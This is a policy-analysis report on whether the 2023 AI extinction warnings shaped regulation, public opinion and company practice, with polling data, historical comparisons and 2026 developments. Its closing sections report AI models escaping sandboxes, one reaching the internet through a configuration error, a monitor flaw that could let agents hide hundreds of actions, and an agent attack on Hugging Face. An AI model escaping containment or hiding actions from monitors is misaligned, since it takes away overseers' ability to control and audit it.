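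Several judgements in the table depend on whether the warnings caused the Bletchley summit. The summit led to the International AI Safety Report and the Seoul promises, and the United States used the occasion to announce its institute. If Sunak would have held a summit on extreme risk without the warnings, the rows for those measures need to change too.

| Measure | Judgement | Reason | Evidence that would change it |
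|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and its focus on extreme risk | Caused, moderate confidence | Sunak turned to extreme risk only after the pause letter and publicly gave experts' warnings as his reason | Papers showing that he planned it before 22 March 2023, or that private briefings alone persuaded him |
| International AI Safety Report | Caused, through the summit | The British government commissioned it at Bletchley from a signatory of both texts | An earlier plan for such a report |
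| UK taskforce's turn to safety, and the institute that replaced it | Hastened or reshaped | The taskforce was already under way, but ministers first wanted it to build British AI | A plan from before the letter to test other developers' models |
| US AI Safety Institute | Hastened or reshaped | NIST already worked on AI risk; the summit supplied an occasion and a British example | Testimony that Commerce officials had planned it before the summit's announcement |
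| Reporting duty in Biden's order | Reshaped, low confidence | It has no known origin before the letter and covers loss of control, which his aides did not list among his worries | Drafts showing who proposed the compute threshold, and when |
| Systemic-risk class in the AI Act | Reshaped, low confidence | Negotiators answered the pause letter with a promise of special rules, and the class appeared eight months later | Negotiators' notes tracing it to Biden's order or to older EU work |
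| Company safety frameworks promised at Seoul | Hastened | Three leading developers had already published theirs, but most of the others appeared near the deadline | Evidence that the later companies had planned theirs anyway |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025, after the window) | Hastened or reshaped | It is a narrower successor to a bill co-sponsored by the extinction statement's publisher | Evidence that Senator Wiener had planned such a law before either text |
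| AI Act as a whole, with basic duties for general-purpose models | Would have happened anyway | The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the member states covered general-purpose systems in 2022 | Testimony that the Act was stalled until the letter |
| Biden's order as a whole | Would have happened anyway | Aides credit ChatGPT and the failure to regulate social media | An insider who says that either text persuaded Biden to act |
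| White House commitments of July 2023 | Would have happened anyway | They came out of the push that officials attribute to ChatGPT | Records showing that the companies offered them because of the extinction statement |
| Science foundation's safety grants | Would have happened anyway | The programme opened in February 2023 | Evidence that the warnings changed the size or subject of the awards |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Would have happened anyway | It deals with intimate images, and its supporters relied on victims' testimony | Sponsors who say that the warnings won them votes |

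## Surveys, experiments and text analysis: what the warnings did to opinion

The warnings could also have influenced policy indirectly, by frightening voters or by getting extinction discussed in newspapers and parliamentary debates until politicians had to respond. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made a similar claim when he said that people now felt safe discussing a slowdown. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by running opinion polls, having people read headlines about AI in experiments, and sorting newspaper articles by the risks they discuss.

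### Support for a pause

On 3 April 2023, five days after newspapers covered the pause letter, the polling company YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine per cent supported a pause, 41 per cent strongly, and 13 per cent opposed it.

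That question gave only one side's reasons. A few days later, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of it. Support for a pause was 61 per cent with the original wording, 60 per cent when YouGov added the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research, and 57 per cent with no arguments from either side.

The think tank Rethink Priorities got a lower figure on 14 April (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). It told 2,444 adults that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not, and estimated that 51 per cent of the public would support one. AI Impacts, a research group that collected such polls, lists another from 2023 in which just under half supported a "legally enforced" pause.

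| Poll, 2023 | What the pollster told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Signatories' number and fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same, plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | Some technology leaders want a pause, others don't | 51% | 25% |
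| Poll listed by AI Impacts | The pause would be "legally enforced" | 49% | 25% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every version, so the public leaned towards a pause, but the size of the majority is much less certain. Some of the 20-point gap between the first and last rows comes from the proposal, since a pause enforced by law is a bigger step than one companies might agree among themselves. Some comes from the answers offered. Elsey and Moss included a neutral option, which 20 per cent chose, while YouGov's respondents had to pick a side or say they weren't sure.

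YouGov concluded that its three wordings made little difference. But it put each one to only about 330 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly five points, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The same wording got 69 per cent one week and 61 the next, which is harder to explain. In the first poll YouGov had just asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, which may have made a pause sound more urgent, and the letter was also fresher news. Elsey and Moss worried that on such an unfamiliar subject pollsters might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot.

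Support for a pause also didn't depend on believing in the danger the Future of Life Institute had described. Women supported a pause more than men did, though they were more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. The oldest respondents were the most supportive and the least likely to think that AI might cause extinction. People who expected extinction within 50 years were more likely to want a pause, but so were people who expected AI to do more harm than good. Similarly, some signatories told Struckman and Kupiec that they had signed out of more ordinary worries.

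### Fear of extinction

In its first poll YouGov also asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. YouGov got almost the same result in the second poll, after it removed earlier questions that might have frightened people and let them answer that such an end was impossible.

The total is 46 per cent in both polls, but answers to another question in the second poll show that the figure is not firm. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of humanity in general, and only 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. Taken literally, the answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears that AI will end humanity also fears that humanity will end. People seem readier to say they are concerned when a pollster names a specific threat.

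Answers about the likelihood of extinction depend even more on the wording. In YouGov's second poll, which set no time limit, 44 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Elsey and Moss asked about specific periods, and estimated that 22 per cent of adults thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9 per cent within ten.

AI ranked below several other threats when pollsters listed them together. It came fifth of nine in YouGov's second poll, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), pandemics and climate change. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI, half as many as chose a pandemic. The extinction statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison few Americans would have made unprompted in April.

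On 2 and 3 June, a few days after the statement was published, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 adults and estimated that 59 per cent of the public agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. (Some accounts mistakenly apply these figures to the pause, which was the subject of the April poll.) It is easy to agree with so general a sentence, and Rethink Priorities warned that agreement might not mean support for particular policies.

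The pollsters also asked how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 per cent, but a minority who gave very high numbers pulled it up. The median was 15 per cent, and the most common answer was about 1 per cent. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more imminent, while 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

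### Did opinion move?

Every poll described so far was taken after the pause letter, so none of them has a baseline. Elsey and Moss cite two earlier polls on regulation. In a Harris poll of 2,050 adults in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, 82 per cent said they would support government regulation of AI. In a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, 55 per cent favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Elsey and Moss repeated the Monmouth question almost word for word in April, and 70 per cent were in favour.

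The rise of 15 points in three months could be an effect of ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the letter, or of the change of pollster. Elsey and Moss recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and adjusted their answers statistically to match the population. The two organisations' results differed far more on another question. In Monmouth's poll 9 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, against 48 per cent in Rethink Priorities', an implausibly large change in opinion for one spring. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and had offered fewer possible answers. The Harris result suggests that most Americans favoured regulation before either warning.

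The cleanest comparison is between two Rethink Priorities polls that used the same method seven weeks apart. Between them, Hinton left Google, Altman testified to the Senate and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The share of adults who worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives was 72 per cent in April and 68 per cent in June. A person picked at random from the June poll had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than one picked from the April poll, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The pollsters couldn't rule out that worry had stayed the same. The polls could not have detected a jump in late March, before the first of them, but the warnings that followed had little visible effect on how much people worried.

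YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Sixteen per cent picked robots or AI and 55 per cent picked nuclear war. The figures were about 17 and 55 per cent when YouGov asked the same question in 2023, so fear of extinction by AI, relative to other threats, had not risen in two years. Even when YouGov later asked about technology of every kind, only 41 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race.

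General unease has grown, however. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a survey in June 2026, reports that Americans have become more concerned about AI in daily life over the years and that worry over lost jobs is rising. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 75 per cent of adult citizens wanted more regulation of AI, 4 per cent wanted less, and 64 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent in an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was developing too fast.

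The closest recent figure on loss of control comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. AI Impacts describes the institute as a pro-caution advocacy organisation, and an off switch, like the extinction statement, is easy to favour when no drawbacks are mentioned.

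These percentages don't measure how much voters care about AI. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, they mostly named the government itself, the economy and immigration, and very few named AI. A senator could have voted for licensing with the support of most constituents, but could also have ignored the subject without losing many votes, and Congress passed no licensing law.

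### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, was among the first in the field to attack the pause letter. She and her colleagues at the DAIR Institute, which she founded, responded with a statement asking people to focus on the harm that companies were already doing. In June 2023 she called talk of an existential threat a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Nature argued in an editorial that month that such talk also fed a race between nations and let a small group of executives dominate the discussion of regulation.

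The quarrel is partly about facts and partly about values. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, think the two camps differ most over whether anybody will soon build an AI that people cannot control. Someone who puts that probability near zero will see every grant for studying it as money taken from the victims of biased software. Others think it likely, and suspect the critics of attending to minor problems while ignoring a catastrophe. The camps also disagree about whether attention and money given to one problem must be taken from the other. Even so, they support many of the same policies, such as audits and impact assessments, and both think companies neglect their responsibilities.

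Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the criticism into a formal argument so that they could test it. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the debate while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

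Their reply on investment is convincing, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They are also right that politicians kept working on present harms. Biden's order dealt with bias and fraud as well as weapons, and Governor Newsom signed bills on faked images while vetoing the one on catastrophic risk. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also supports their point. Their reply about the executives is weaker. They point out that academics and others signed the extinction statement too, but the list of signatories doesn't show who got to meet the prime minister, and Sunak met three chief executives.

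Swoboda and colleagues concede that the warnings could cause some distraction from present harms, for example if a developer had to choose between cleaning biased training data and preparing for loss of control. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is partly a defence of his employer's campaign. The critics' best example is probably Britain, where ministers built an institute to test for extreme risks and put off legislation on other AI risks. Even that doesn't show that Sunak would have legislated on bias without the extinction warnings.

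Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not choose them to fit the results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its current harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. All then rated their concern about different risks.

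The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks, but concern about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation did not change. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, that concern should have fallen. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones throughout. This fits a Rethink Priorities survey in which people of all ages tended to agree both that AI was a significant danger and that ethics should come before speculation.

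The experiments are good evidence against the simple idea that one fear pushes out another. But participants read only a few headlines and answered minutes later, so the study can't show whether the added concern lasted a week, or what months of coverage would do. Many must have already seen the warnings in the news, so one more headline would matter less.

On a rating scale, people can also say they are very concerned about everything, whereas parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. Gebru's complaint was mainly about the people who allocate that time and money. Showing headlines to members of the public, as Hoes and Gilardi did, cannot reveal how regulators spend their time. A better test of her claim would track grants, staff and committee hours over several years.

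### What Swedish newspapers printed

In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues studied public debate in Sweden through the opinion pages of its leading newspapers. They were interested in agenda-setting, the theory that the press has more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they think. Sweden suits this question because earlier research there found that the public comes to regard subjects as more important when the news covers them heavily. It is also Tegmark's home country, and he often appears in its press as an expert.

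A search of a newspaper archive found 318 opinion articles that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. Excluding those that mentioned it only in passing left 74. Three Swedish-speaking researchers, an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist, divided these among themselves and categorized each one. An article counted as about short-term risk if its core argument concerned a concrete, current problem, and about long-term risk if it concerned a hypothetical or existential threat.

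Eleven of the 74 articles were about long-term risk, 31 were about short-term risk, and 32 had no core argument about risk. Articles of all kinds became more frequent from January 2023, after ChatGPT's release and before the pause letter, and those on short-term risk increased the most. One of the long-term articles, which accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared in the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten on 18 February 2023, nearly five weeks before the date on the letter. Six days later the paper printed a piece titled, in translation, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Swedish readers could therefore read both the warning and the criticism that it was a distraction before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter.

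Moa Johansson co-wrote both that second article and the study. She and her colleagues disclose this, and a colleague coded the article.

Extinction hardly entered political debate, at least on these pages. Politicians wrote either 12 or 14 of the articles (the paper's breakdown doesn't add up to its total), but none about long-term risk. Campaign groups wrote none about it either. Eleven articles in almost 24 years were about long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of them, and joint teams from universities and industry wrote two. The academics were mostly economists, philosophers and mathematicians, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven. No computer scientist wrote about long-term risk.

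Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians are steering the Swedish debate, but their evidence only shows who writes opinion articles. Ministers have other ways to set an agenda, and the study didn't examine speeches or parliamentary records. The sample is also small, at 74 texts, and each coder seems to have worked alone on a share of them, so there is no measure of how often two coders would have agreed on a category.

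The Swedish team also reviews other studies of the press, which suggest that coverage differs between countries. Xian and colleagues examined English-language news about tools such as ChatGPT and found that coverage surged with major releases and policy debates. British and Australian newspapers wrote more about regulation and security, while American newspapers wrote more about business and technology. An earlier study by Nguyen, whose sample ended before the warnings, found that 47 per cent of English-language news articles centred on AI explicitly mentioned risks. These were cybercrime, false information, surveillance and biased data. In Canada, Dandurand and colleagues argue that newspapers have avoided controversy about AI to protect an industry the country is proud of. None of these studies separates the effect of the letters from that of the new models.

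### How far the studies agree

In the polls, the experiments and the Swedish articles, people paid more attention to present harms than to extinction, and concern about extinction did not displace other concerns. After ChatGPT's release, the number of Swedish articles on short-term risk grew faster than the number on long-term risk. Hoes and Gilardi raised concern about catastrophe without lowering any other concern. The 2026 polls suggest that as Americans became warier of AI, they were thinking mostly of jobs.

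The warnings probably did not influence policy through public pressure, because the measures they most plausibly affected dealt with extreme risk, which voters seldom raised themselves. They more likely worked through a few officials and ministers, such as Sunak. Public opinion may still have helped by making such decisions politically safe, since a broad majority mildly supported action on extreme risk.

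Earlier research cited by Bruinsma and colleagues found that Swedish voters took their views on computers and robots from the parties, rather than the other way round. If that holds for AI, extinction will stay a minority concern in Sweden until politicians there begin to talk about it.

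## How 2023 compares with earlier and later alarms

Governments made a binding rule sooner after the 2023 AI warnings than after five earlier alarms raised by scientists. The US Commerce Department sent AI companies a compulsory survey ten months after the pause letter. But that rule lasted less than a year, and no treaty on frontier models has followed.

This comparison measures the time from each warning to the first rule with penalties for breaking it, and to the day the first treaty limiting the danger opened for signature. A short interval doesn't prove that the warning caused the rule, for the same reasons that cause is hard to establish in 2023.

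### Five warnings and what followed

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb at the University of Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a secret report urging the secretary of war not to drop it on Japan without warning. They wanted the United States to demonstrate it in a desert or on a barren island first, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. On 17 July Leo Szilard, who had helped to write the report, sent President Truman a petition with 70 signatures, asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. The petition almost certainly never reached him, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in August 1946, as many of the same scientists had urged, but a plan for international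 control failed at the United Nations.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell read the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to reporters in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories were prominent intellectuals, most of them physicists, and included Albert Einstein, who had signed it shortly before his death. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Governments did not give up war, but eight years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbade nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The manifesto deserves little credit for the idea, since India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing in April 1954, after fallout from an American test hit a Japanese fishing boat.

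The public warning about genetic engineering came in July 1974, seven months before the Asilomar conference in California, to which the alarm is usually dated. A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until somebody had assessed the dangers. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. At Asilomar, about 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the US research, turned these into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that broke the guidelines could lose their grants, but companies spending their own money could ignore them. Congress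 considered bills to close that gap in 1977 but passed none.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published their warning about the ozone layer on 28 June 1974. They calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Oregon banned most CFC sprays from March 1977, and in October 1978 the federal government barred companies from making them. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which bound them to halve CFC production.

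The last case concerns AI. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, released an open letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva ever since, but no treaty restricting them is in force.

| Warning | First binding rule | Years | First treaty limiting the danger | Years |
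|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 11 June 1945 | US Atomic Energy Act, 1 August 1946 | 1.1 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 18.2 |
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 9 July 1955 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 8.1 | The same | 8.1 |
| Berg's letter on recombinant DNA, 26 July 1974 | NIH guidelines, 23 June 1976 | 1.9 | Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms, 15 May 2000 | 25.8 |
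| Molina and Rowland on ozone, 28 June 1974 | US ban on most CFC sprays, 15 October 1978 | 4.3 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 13.2 |
| Letter on autonomous weapons, 28 July 2015 | None | over 11 so far | None | over 11 so far |
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | US survey of AI companies, 26 January 2024 | 0.8 | None | 3.7 so far |

Several of these entries need caveats. The Atomic Energy Act gave the government a monopoly and tightened secrecy, which was far from what Franck's committee wanted. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned nuclear explosions before the test ban did, but only in Antarctica, where nobody was testing. The recombinant DNA count falls to 1.3 years if it starts at Asilomar. The AI count rises to 2.4 years if it ends with the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which still apply, unlike the American survey.

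The closest thing to an AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on frontier models. Governments had begun work on it before the warnings. The lack of a treaty after less than four years is not unusual, since the quickest of the older cases took eight.

### What helped

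Berg's letter had the narrowest demand. He and his colleagues listed the experiments that should stop, so any biologist could tell whether a planned one was included. The signatories of the pause letter wanted to halt the training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a threshold nobody outside the labs could measure. A narrow demand isn't enough, though. The researchers who signed the 2015 letter on weapons also wanted to ban only one category, but the armies that would have had to give it up wanted to keep it.

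The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law because it controlled the research funding. No agency has that power over frontier AI, since companies pay for the training themselves. The EU's power to keep a model off the European market is a partial substitute.

CFC sprays disappeared early, when the loss of ozone was still only a prediction, because manufacturers had cheap alternatives. They could switch to other propellants or to pumps, and many customers had already stopped buying the old cans. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder, and governments did not limit that use until chemical companies expected to be able to sell replacements. An AI developer told not to train a more capable model has no comparable substitute to sell.

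Visible harm may get too much credit for prompting policy. People saw the sick crew of the Japanese fishing boat and read about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth. That built support for a test ban, but so did the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Antarctic ozone hole is a less certain example. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator at Montreal, later played down its influence because nobody had proved its cause at the time.

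The test ban also had the advantage that each side could detect atmospheric tests from its own territory, so neither had to trust the other or admit inspectors. The treaty left out underground tests, which could be hard to tell from earthquakes. Training a model is more like an underground test, since an outsider can't easily see what is running in a data centre.

### The alarms nobody remembers

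Discussions of AI often cite Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol because they worked. A sample of famous warnings will therefore contain too many successes, and any lesson drawn from it will be too hopeful. A volunteer-edited online list of open letters by academics provides a rough check. It covers 32 letters from 1990 to 2023 and has a column for whether governments or others met the demand. The column is marked "yes" for one letter, "no" for ten, and "not applicable" or a similar abbreviation for nine. It is blank for the other twelve, including the pause letter.

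The only success was a 2011 letter in which 83 internet engineers asked the US Congress not to pass two bills against online piracy. They were asking politicians not to act, which is easier than getting them to act, and large websites also protested against the bills.

The column isn't reliable. It records a failure for the 2020 letter that asked the World Health Organization to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19, though the organisation later did so. It is blank for a 2021 letter against harmful fishing subsidies, though members of the World Trade Organization agreed to ban some of them the following year. A yes or no also can't show that governments met a demand in part, which is the usual result. The list omits the extinction statement and the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, and starts too late to include the other four cases. Even so, one clear success in 11 decided cases is a useful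 corrective to the example of Asilomar.

### The call to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, counted more than 29,000 signatures soon after publication. The signatories included Bengio and Wozniak, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter.

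The prohibition would last until the conditions were met, whereas the pause could have ended after six months. In that respect the signatories asked for much more than their predecessors, though they left existing models alone. No government has adopted the ban. Trump has ordered the American government to call AI "super intelligence", so its term for what the signatories wanted to prohibit now also covers every chatbot. Few Americans seem to like the term. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cites a poll in which 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent "super intelligence".

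### The call to pace the frontier

The next large warning came on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of the leading developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Dario Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. A day later, more than 1,200 people had signed. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

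The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly design their own successors, so that each generation arrives faster than the last. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with someone able to verify that every company had stopped.

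This request was smaller than the pause letter's and came from people better placed to carry it out. It also depended entirely on Washington. A document that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on its website on 4 September instead called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing that third parties could verify, since AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

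Eight days later Amodei, the head of one laboratory, published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had signed the extinction statement in 2023 but not the pause letter, and he still thinks a pause "made little sense back then". He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any serious degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling more capable ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argues, the models showed the faults that researchers needed to understand, and an extra year or two would be well spent.

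One weakness in his argument is that the pause letter's signatories also wanted time to write safety protocols and set up auditors, and neither job needed a dangerous model to study. Companies were still working on both in 2026.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it followed its own safety rules, including during training. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

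Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not protect people from a model that escapes during testing.

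The governments whose help the third step required reacted badly. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. But later that month the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

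### How much the companies have done

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators within about five weeks, at least in form. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, the company said it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the essay extended an existing arrangement.

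METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study published on 5 November, showed the limits of such access. The work had begun before the evaluators' commitment. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. He has a point, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement much as they used to trust the company's.

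ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. One month is too short to show whether the September essay changed anything, but the finding shows how much a company would have to give up to slow down.

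Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with five principles for American law. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide some means of pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

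In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports most of the five but thinks the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies still have trade secrets to protect. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If they all did, Amodei's argument about authoritarian states would no longer apply, and the disagreement would be about whether companies can build the technology safely at all.

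### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The text is one page long and commits them to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems they were not meant to reach;
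2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal means of enforcing it. The signatories thought turning the steps into law might make sense "over time".

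The accord improves on Biden's 2023 White House commitments by setting deadlines, which most of them lacked. Officials agreed the dates with the companies on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for the controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then. In early December it was therefore too soon to tell whether the companies had kept the accord. A company that misses a date faces only embarrassment, unless a regulator decides that it has misled the public.

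The accord contains no limit on pace. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is close to Amodei's second step. This exposes them to a legal risk that the pause letter's organisers hardly discussed. Competitors who agree to slow production together may be breaking antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A joint pause in 2023 could have carried the same risk. The law firm also describes a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would write risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation into law, but it had not passed when the firm wrote in late October.

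### Pauses that no letter caused

OpenAI stopped some training in 2026, which no company had done in response to the pause letter. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test a system.

The second pause began in September, after a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, far less than the six months proposed in the pause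 letter.

Outsiders have only partly confirmed the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

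The pauses fit Altman's advice to the Senate in one respect, since they depended on tests instead of dates. OpenAI stopped when its containment failed and started again when it judged the containment repaired. However, it chose the test and decided for itself whether it had passed, and other companies kept training.

### Letters or break-ins?

The attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, about two weeks before *Pacing the Frontier*. It may therefore have caused both the later warnings and the measures that followed them, much as nuclear fallout prompted both the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and the campaign for a test ban. Amodei names the attack as one of his two reasons for writing. He says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

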